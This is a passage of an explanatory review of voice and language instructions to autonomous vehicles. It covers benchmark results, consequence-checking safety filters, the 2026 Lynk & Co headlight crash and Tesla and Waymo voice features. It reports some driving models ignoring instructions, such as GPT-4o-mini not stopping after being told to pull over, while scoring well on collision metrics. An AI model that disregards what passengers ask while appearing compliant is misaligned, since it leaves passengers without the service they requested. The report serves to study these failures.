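Almost all of the cases in which Alpamayo 1.5 appears to follow an instruction at 15 metres, nearly a third of the total, are coincidence. Extra training on 54 drives guided by Google Maps made Alpamayo 2 Super far more responsive to instructions. Even so, removing the passenger's words made no clear difference to its average error on the first set of recordings. The error score used in the doScenes experiments can therefore fail to detect when a model follows an instruction, as well as when it doesn't.

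Part of the low accuracy comes from the recordings. A car that has approached a junction at speed to go straight on may be unable to turn in the last five metres, and the model cannot slow it down earlier because the recording is fixed. But this cannot explain Qwen-Drive's results, because the model received the same approaches with and without the command label.

### Three wordings of one request

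The pairs in Language2Drive also test the effect of wording more cleanly than doScenes does, because the three versions of each instruction have the same meaning and success criteria. No system completed both halves of any pair in all three wordings.

SimLingo completed 15 of the 128 instructions in at least one wording. Based on the published totals, six of these worked in all three wordings, three in two, and six in only one. Replacing a wording that worked with one of the other two would therefore still lead to success in 42 of 60 possible swaps, or 70%. Alpamayo 1.5 was less consistent, as the result changed with the wording for three quarters of the instructions it completed at least once. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because a model that samples its output can drive differently when given an identical prompt.

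LMDrive appears more reliable, but it may have ignored the instructions. It completed 14 instructions in every wording, and those runs make up 42 of its 47 successes, yet it never completed the opposite instruction as well. Consistency across wordings is a good sign only if the car also changes its behaviour when the meaning changes.

This is a serious problem for a paraphrase check on an end-to-end model, because the car drives from the passenger's instruction, u, while the passenger approves the paraphrase, p. If a change of wording turns success into failure three times in ten, p might have produced different driving from u. The obvious remedy is to discard u after the passenger says "yes" and drive from p. If the car used only a limited set of standard sentences for p, its developers could also test each of them beforehand.

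Some evidence suggests that cars follow requests more often when they also receive them in a standard form. At 15 metres from the stop line, Qwen-Drive followed 43% of requests given as a sentence and 78% when it also received a command label. Qu and colleagues convert each request into a standard phrase, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic", and give this to the driving step along with the original words. When they passed on only the original words, the share of requests that the car fulfilled fell from 90% to 65%. Most of the requests it no longer fulfilled were paraphrases or commands in Chinese.

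Translating requests into formal commands can remove the effect of wording, provided the translation is right. Song and colleagues gave Autoware.Flex three versions of a request to pass a broken traffic light, one of which was "Traffic light is crazy! It is always red." All three became the same script, so the driving software received identical input. The same happened with three versions of a request to keep to the left lane. The test covered only six sentences, however, and translation accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt. In a similar system by Seegert and colleagues, accuracy on 200 requests dropped from 97% to 73% when worked examples were removed from the language model's prompt.

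### Spoken commands in real vehicles

Few of these systems have driven a real car. Researchers at Purdue University tested one that has, called Talk2Drive. According to the university's *Speaking commands to large language models inside an autonomous vehicle*, a microphone in the console picks up the command, language models in the cloud interpret it, and the vehicle follows the instructions they generate.

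*LLM4AD* (2024) reports results for Talk2Drive with GPT-4 as the language model. The commands had three levels of directness, and the main score was the *takeover rate*, which reflects how often the human driver took back control. Talk2Drive cut this rate by 56.3% or more depending on the driving scenario, in some cases to zero. A memory module that adapts the driving to each person's preferences reduced the rate further, from between 0.14 and 0.29 to 0.07.

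Fewer takeovers suggest that drivers were more comfortable with what the car did, which matters for a system meant to personalise driving. They are weaker evidence that the system interpreted instructions correctly. A driver who asks for a slightly larger gap and gets a slightly lower speed may not bother to take over. A takeover also happens after the car has begun to act, so the takeover rate cannot show whether the driver could have spotted a misunderstanding beforehand.

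*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reran the published Talk2Drive code with several language models, mainly to examine delays and whether the models' values suited the task. In this code, the language model's output becomes a shell command, a line of text that the car's computer executes directly. The study presents its results as proof that safety-relevant failures exist and does not estimate how common they are.

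Autoware.Flex has also driven a real vehicle in a parking lot. It followed all three requests reported: to stop three metres rather than one metre from a pedestrian, to use the opposite lane to pass a traffic cone, and to wait longer in front of an obstacle. Seegert and colleagues tried basic commands on their research vehicle but did their main test in simulation, where 29 of 30 runs succeeded and one failed because of a server error. All 30 runs used the same route and the same few requests, so the result shows that the software ran reliably but gives little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar requests.

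### Checking consequences instead of words

Any of these systems can misinterpret an instruction, so some designers add a check on the car's planned actions. This check can prevent a crash without any information about what the passenger meant.

Autoware.Flex does this with rules that its developers derived from simulations. Each rule covers one setting in the driving software and lists the conditions for changing it, such as whether the car is moving, how fast, and what it has detected. The system ignores a command that has no matching rule. If a rule matches but its conditions are not met, the system keeps checking for ten seconds and drops the command if they are still unmet. Accepted changes are temporary, and the car later returns to its normal settings.

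The rule for ignoring a traffic light requires the car to be stationary and to have detected a light. It does not require evidence that the light is broken, so an impatient passenger could also make the car ignore a working red light. Song and colleagues accept that a user who overrides the system in this way takes on responsibility for safety.

Qu and colleagues check both the wording of a command and its consequences. They tested the wording check on 138 commands, of which 105 were safe, 23 were unsafe and 10 were borderline. The unsafe ones included requests to tailgate and to run a red light. The decision model, Jev, refused or queried all 23 unsafe commands and blocked none of the safe ones. This is an excellent result, but the test was small and the researchers wrote it themselves. With only 23 unsafe commands, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

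The second check runs every half second while the car drives:

1. A small prediction model estimates how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds if the car keeps its lane and speed, changes lane, speeds up or slows down.
2. Ordinary code works out whether each action leads to a collision, and how close any near miss would be.
3. The code describes each outcome in a short phrase, such as "COLLISION within 1.5 s".
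4. Jev picks the action that best suits the request from those predicted to be safe.

In simulated motorway merging, these predictions reduced the share of trips that ended in a collision from 26.0% to 2.4%. In replayed traffic from two Californian motorways, the share fell from 48.2% to 2.8%. Assuming that other vehicles would hold their speed worked about as well, with collisions in 2.8% of the simulated trips and 1.8% of the replayed ones. The main advantage of the learned predictions was that the car stopped sooner when asked, because the simpler method often treated braking as a rear-end collision risk.

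The car did what the passenger wanted in 93% of trials covering 24 scored commands. A request to go faster counted as fulfilled if the average speed was at least 2 metres per second higher than in the same scene without a command, and a request to stop counted if the final speed was below 1 metre per second. In most failures, the car changed speed too little, or nearly stopped when asked to slow down. Some successes would have happened without an instruction. The system let another car merge 92.5% of the time when asked, but the other car got in front 75% of the time even without the request. The simulator also gave the system the exact position of every vehicle, and the researchers have not tested it on a real car.

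In one replayed scene, a passenger asks to move to the left lane while another car is approaching in it at 18 metres per second. Without predictions of what each action would lead to, the car turns left at once and collides 0.95 seconds later. With them, it waits 1.5 seconds and then moves left safely. But if the system had misread the request as "move right" and the right lane had been empty, the predictions would have shown no danger and the car would have moved right. The filter checks each action against the traffic but cannot check whether it is what the passenger wanted.

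In the experiments, when GPT-4o-mini replaced Jev as the decision maker, with the same interpreted commands and predictions, it collided on only 2.2% of trips. But it usually did not stop when asked, and it averaged 20.1 metres per second after being told to pull over, compared with 4.0 for Jev. The two had similar collision rates, so that measure alone would not show the difference.

Autoware.Flex's translation errors suggest that safe but unwanted actions could be common. It mistranslated 26 of 200 test items, and in 13 of those it chose the right setting but the wrong value. Its published example rule looks up the setting but not the value. If other rules work this way, the same conditions would apply to "prefer the left lane" and "prefer the right lane".

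A car also needs to do more than refuse dangerous requests. You et al. tested six cases in which the car should refuse, fall back on something safe or carry out a limited version of the request. Across the six systems, three refusals succeeded, but all 24 trials that called for a fallback or a limited version failed. A passenger who asks to stop somewhere dangerous will still want to get out after a refusal, so the car needs to find a better place nearby.

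A paraphrase check can catch some errors that a consequence filter misses. If the car says "I'll move to the right lane", a passenger who asked for the left will probably object. Neither safeguard would catch the car stopping smoothly and legally beside the wrong white van.

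## Vehicles in use: incidents, design limits and rules

A misunderstood voice command has already led to a crash on a public road, although the driver was only asking the car to turn off the reading lights.

### A request to turn off the reading lights

On 25 February 2026, the owner of a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker Geely, was driving fast at night on an unlit highway. He told the car to turn off the cabin reading light, and the headlights went out as well. He then asked it to turn them back on. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the system replied that the "operation could not be completed". The car hit the guardrail. News18a (2026) reported no injuries.

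Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo the next evening. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), he said that the company had already sent out a software update and that drivers could now switch off a moving car's headlights only by hand.

*Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) cites a dashcam video of the crash and Mu Jun's confirmation that a voice command had mistakenly turned off the headlights of a moving Z20. The wording of the command, the failed attempts to restore the lights and the claim that the driver could not see the barrier are less well established, because they come mainly from the driver.

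Reports also disagree about who triggered the command and when the crash happened. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes the command to a passenger. News18a's report of 26 February (2026) puts the crash in the early hours of the 25th, while others put it in the evening.

The most important disagreement here is over the wording of the command. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) gives it as "turn off the reading light". In a report of 1 March, News18a (2026) gives it as "turn off all reading lights", which the software took to mean "turn off all vehicle lights". Dropping the word "reading" would be enough to explain the error in News18a's version, but in Global Times' version the software also had to change one light to all of them. The update restricted what the voice system may control, but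 in the statement Global Times quotes, Mu Jun did not explain whether the software had misheard the command or misinterpreted it.

### Whether a spoken confirmation would have helped

A confirmation question might not have prevented the mistake. If the car had recognized the driver's words correctly and repeated them in its question ("You'd like the reading light off?"), he would have agreed without learning that the command was wrong. A question based on the command, such as "Turn off all the lights?", would have contained the error, but a driver thinking about the lamps above his head could easily take "all the lights" to mean all the reading lamps. The mistake would have been hard to miss only if the question had named the headlights. To do that, the software would have had to work out which lamps "all" covered before asking the question.

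The delay would have done no harm, because the headlights stay on while the car waits for an answer, and a reading lamp can safely shine for another four seconds. But a car should never ask for confirmation before turning headlights on. Seegert and colleagues timed a voice exchange on their own system at 3.5 seconds, and in that time a car moving at 100 kilometres per hour would travel 97 metres in the dark.

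A driver on an unlit highway has little attention to spare for a question about cabin lamps. If the car confirmed every small request, he would probably have said "yes" out of habit. A question about headlights would be rare, so drivers would be more likely to notice it. According to Gasgoo, some manufacturers' software already checks the speed, the time of day and whether the car is moving, then either rejects a dangerous lighting command or asks for a second confirmation.

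Rejecting a command to turn off the headlights at night is better than asking the user to confirm it. This follows from the formula for what a "yes" is worth. Hardly anyone wants to drive at night without headlights, so nearly every such command must be a mistake. If 990 out of 1,000 are mistakes, and users catch 80% of the mistakes and accept 98% of the genuine requests, they approve 198 mistakes and about 10 genuine requests. About 95% of the approved commands are then wrong. These numbers are illustrative, but the result holds whenever an action is almost never wanted. Refusing all 1,000 commands would inconvenience ten people, who could still use the switch.

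A confirmation also would not have helped once the lights were out, because the driver knew immediately what had happened and needed a fast way to reverse it. Owners told Gasgoo that drivers can force the lights on by pulling and holding the high-beam lever, then restart the system later. A driver who didn't know this had only seconds to discover it in the dark.

### The same request in other cars

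The crash prompted owners of other electric cars to try similar commands. News18a's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) collected results for five brands.

| Brand | Response to a spoken request to turn off the lights | What customer service said |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr | Obeyed "turn off all lights" while driving | Voice control of this normally works only in Park |
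| Deepal (S05) | Obeyed the same command at once | "Actual operation takes precedence" |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first | – |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park | – |
| XPeng | Allowed it only through a shortcut the owner had set up | Drivers must turn off low beams by hand |

These were informal tests by owners, with no common procedure, and another software version might behave differently. Ismail, citing the news site CnEVPost, reports that the cars mostly blocked commands that named the headlights, but some models accepted broader commands for any or all lights. The software probably compared the request with a list of forbidden phrases and only afterwards worked out which lamps "all lights" included. A check on the final action would catch both wordings, because the list of lamps to switch off would include the headlights either way. The rule filters in research systems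 such as Autoware.Flex check the final command in this way.

Zeekr's customer service described a restriction that owners had just seen fail. The company may have intended the restriction and built it badly, or the support staff may have been describing another version. Either way, an owner who had asked the company beforehand would have been falsely reassured. News18a reported that by 8 March Zeekr had changed how its cars handle vague commands and had begun to review safety-related functions across all its models.

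The fault was avoidable without better voice recognition. Owners of other models from the same brand told Gasgoo that their cars refused to turn off the lights while in Drive, so the company had a safeguard. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that it was better to see the incident as a stage in the development of new-energy vehicles than as a failure of product quality. Zhang also expects voice recognition to take five to ten years or longer to mature. Gasgoo suggests that manufacturers neglect safeguards against dangerous requests because customers rarely praise a car for refusing one but quickly complain when it fails to understand a simple request.

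Manual-only control works well for headlights because keeping them on at night is safe almost everywhere, and the software can do that without understanding the driver. Stopping is harder to restrict because it can be the safest or the most dangerous thing to do, depending on the place. Banning verbal instructions about stopping would also remove a useful source of information. Tandon and colleagues describe a car that parks beside a wheelchair ramp and fails to recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. The passenger may be the only one who can tell the car to move, and a robotaxi has no switch or wheel for them to use instead.

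### What Tesla and Waymo let people control by voice

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The AI assistant Grok, which Tesla added to the same cars in July 2025, could at first hold a conversation but not control anything (Electrek, 2026). An update in December 2025 let drivers set a destination and add or reorder stops by talking to Grok. If FSD is on, the car then drives there, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025). In July 2026, Tesla extended Grok's control to phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox.

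As late as April 2026, Tesla stated on its support page that Grok "does not issue commands to your vehicle". Either the page was out of date or Tesla did not count a destination as a command. With FSD engaged, the distinction matters little because a new destination can change which way the car turns at the next junction. But the driver can still intervene, and has more time to notice a wrong destination than a wrong lane change.

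Tesla's older voice control recognizes a short list of phrases. DROIDS Newsletter's *Musk says Tesla FSD will get Grok voice controls by fall* describes a request for heated seats that the car misunderstood three times. The writer has since learned the phrases that work, such as "Wipers On". These phrases are somewhat like the fixed vocabulary of air traffic control, except that she had to learn them by trial and error.

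Commands about driving itself are the next step. In June 2026, a customer named Kristin Hendricks asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, for the ability to talk to Grok as one would to an Uber driver. Tesla Oracle's *Grok to issue voice commands to FSD* quotes his reply that this would arrive "in about 3 months or so". Her three examples would each test a paraphrase check differently:

- "Turn right here" is urgent, and the meaning of "here" shifts as the car moves.
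- "Drop us off right here, we'll walk due to traffic" contains a reason. The reason tells the car that the passengers would accept a stop short of their destination, but a paraphrase that repeated only "drop you off here" would not reveal whether the car had used it.
- "Drop at entrance first, then park far away" has a second half that the car carries out after everyone has got out. No passenger is left to notice a mistake.

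A month later, another owner asked to be able to point out a house in words and have the car remember it for future visits. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, answered "Working on it", according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026), a Chinese report on the project. If the car stored the wrong house, it would repeat the error on every visit until someone corrected it. For now, according to the same report, drivers who want FSD to take a different route at a junction can sometimes influence its choice by switching on the turn signal early. This instruction is very limited, but it has a fixed meaning, and the flashing arrow on the dashboard immediately confirms which direction the driver selected, though not that FSD will turn.

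Musk's three months ended in September. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in late November. Neither Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* nor Anderson's (2026) *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* lists spoken driving commands among the version's features, so the voice control had probably been delayed.

Version 15 includes a preview that a voice interface could use. The screen recreates the surrounding street and shows FSD's planned turns, roundabout exits and parking places. This comes closer than a sentence to showing the planned trajectory. However, Anderson found the fine detail unreliable, because kerbs and lane markings sometimes shift or change shape. This makes it harder to tell whether the car will stop at the kerb or in the traffic lane.

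The preview also gives the user no simple way to reject FSD's choice. Sawyer Merritt, who tried the system for about 25 minutes, could see which parking space FSD had chosen, but nothing happened when he tapped a different one. He had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn FSD back on, after which the car parked where he wanted. A robotaxi passenger could not take over in this way, so a similar display would let them see an error but not correct it.

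FSD can also save a lasting preference without a verbal instruction. It slows down for speed cameras, and if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, it saves the override. The driver might dislike slowing there, or someone might have been following too closely both times. Nedelea doesn't mention any prompt asking the driver for the reason.

Waymo has been more restrictive. In July 2026 it put Google's Gemini assistant into the Ojai, its newest robotaxi. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi* reports that riders can ask it to adjust the climate, answer questions about landmarks and help them learn a language, but describes no way for them to influence the driving. The assistant stays inactive until a rider starts using it. A misheard request can therefore set the wrong cabin temperature but cannot change the car's path.

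Separating the assistant from the driving software could still confuse riders. A rider who has been chatting with the car may reasonably expect it to act on "stop here, I feel sick". If the assistant replied sympathetically but had no connection to the driving software, the rider might wait for a stop that was not coming. No one has reported such a case. Designers could prevent it by having the assistant say that it cannot stop the car and direct the rider to a control that can.

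None of these accounts describes a spoken confirmation question before Grok or Gemini acts. FSD previews its path on the screen whether or not anyone has given an instruction.

### When the speaker is a police officer

People outside the car also need to give it instructions. Tandon and colleagues reviewed incidents in which autonomous vehicles stopped at the wrong time or place. When one can no longer drive safely, it normally enters a *minimal risk condition*, in which it slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. This reduces the risk of a collision but can leave the car in the way. In several cases, vehicles stopped in the middle of traffic and police officers could not get them to move without help from the company's remote staff.

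In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance crew. A first responder had to steer it away by hand. At a California legislative hearing in 2024, a witness described a vehicle that drove away from officers during a traffic stop. In San Francisco in 2022, police stopped a driverless car that was travelling at night with its headlights off. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. An officer can tell a human driver to stay put and switch on the lights. Tandon and colleagues conclude that vehicles should be able to understand such instructions.

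These cases provide little evidence about how well autonomous cars understand speech. The review does not record what the officers said or whether any microphone was connected to the driving software. The cars seem to have had no way to take a spoken order, and so could not have misunderstood one. A company that keeps speech away from the driving avoids accidents like the Lynk & Co crash, but, as these cases show, an officer beside a stopped car must then wait for remote staff.

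If a car accepted orders from people outside it, a paraphrase check would be less useful to a police officer than to a passenger, because the officer may have only seconds and may be directing several vehicles at once. The car also has to judge whether the speaker has the authority to give the order. "Drive forward" may be a lawful order from a police officer and a dangerous one from a bystander, and the car could paraphrase it correctly in both cases. Tandon and colleagues therefore suggest that a vehicle should separately estimate what an instruction means and whether its source is legitimate before it overrides its normal driving rules.

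Hand signals may be the easier starting point. One neural network in the review recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. An independent assessment by the testing company TÜV SÜD found that some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures. Like aviation phrases, gestures have the advantage of being few and having standard meanings. But the 97% comes from controlled conditions, and Tandon and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well such methods would work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden.

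### Buttons, updates and liability

China's industry ministry proposed rules on physical controls thirteen days before the Z20 crashed. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) dates the draft of the mandatory national standard to 12 February. The draft would ban gear selection by touchscreen alone and require separate physical buttons for several essential functions. News18a lists turn signals and windscreen wipers among them.

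Rules that require physical buttons and rules that limit voice control solve different problems. With a headlight switch in easy reach, the Z20's driver might have restored the lights in a second, but the switch would not have stopped the voice system from turning them off. Lynk & Co's update disabled that voice command while the car is moving, but Mu Jun's statement did not mention any new physical control. A car needs both protections, because another software fault could also turn off the lights. Zhang, despite his mild view of the crash, called for clearer national standards and safety boundaries.

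Lynk & Co fixed the cars remotely within about a day, whereas an owner who had to wait for a workshop appointment would have driven with the fault for much longer. Global Times presents this speed as an advantage of software-based cars. The company did not issue a formal recall, however, and Caixin Global reports that some experts wanted one for the sake of transparency. A manufacturer can send an update immediately and still publish a formal account of the defect. That account could establish whether the fault lay in recognising the driver's words or in interpreting them. Chinese authorities have required companies to register software upgrades since a notice in February 2025, but registration does not necessarily make the cause of a fault public.

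Chinese law may also give the driver a claim for compensation. Lei Wen, a lawyer at Guangdong Huaibo Law Firm, told Gasgoo that under Article 1203 of the Civil Code, a person harmed by a defective product can seek compensation from its manufacturer or seller. Lei thinks this could cover a voice system that turns off the headlights by mistake in a car with no physical emergency control. The manufacturer's liability might be smaller if it supplied a complete manual and proper safety warnings.

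A manual can describe every position of a switch but not every sentence that software might misinterpret, so it is a weak safeguard for a system that accepts ordinary speech. The driver of the Z20 used a sensible phrase for a harmless request, and it is hard to see what warning would have led him to avoid it. A confirmation question might create a similar difficulty, because a manufacturer could point to the driver's "yes" as evidence that he had accepted the action. Lei does not discuss this. If courts accepted the argument, manufacturers would benefit from asking questions even when the questions caught few errors.

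Tandon and colleagues describe IEEE P3474, a draft standard that proposes test scenarios and measurements to assess whether people on the road can understand and predict an autonomous vehicle's behavior. Their examples are unclear right of way and encounters with pedestrians. A similar test for spoken instructions would have to include requests like "turn off all the lights", which a vehicle could interpret in a dangerous way that the speaker did not intend.

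### No count of commands or misunderstandings

One crash is not enough to calculate an error rate, because it could have come from a fault that affected one command in a thousand or one in ten million. In the statements that Gasgoo and Global Times quote, Lynk & Co does not say how many lighting commands its cars received or how many went wrong.

The accident also took some bad luck, since the car misread the command on an unlit road, the driver failed to restore the lights, and a barrier was in his path. On a lit city street, another driver might have lost the headlights in the same way, turned them back on with the lever and told nobody. Something like this had probably happened before, because owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash. Their experience became public only after a video of an accident spread online.

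Misunderstandings about driving are likely to be even harder to trace. If a passenger asks a robotaxi to stop by one white van and it stops neatly beside another, nothing is damaged and no one has a reason to file a report. Reporting is uneven even for failures that obstruct an ambulance. Tandon and colleagues complain that public and private organisations run separate reporting systems, and they describe their own set of incidents as a small sample. Of the eleven entries in their table, five come from a single legislative hearing and one concerns a food-delivery robot.
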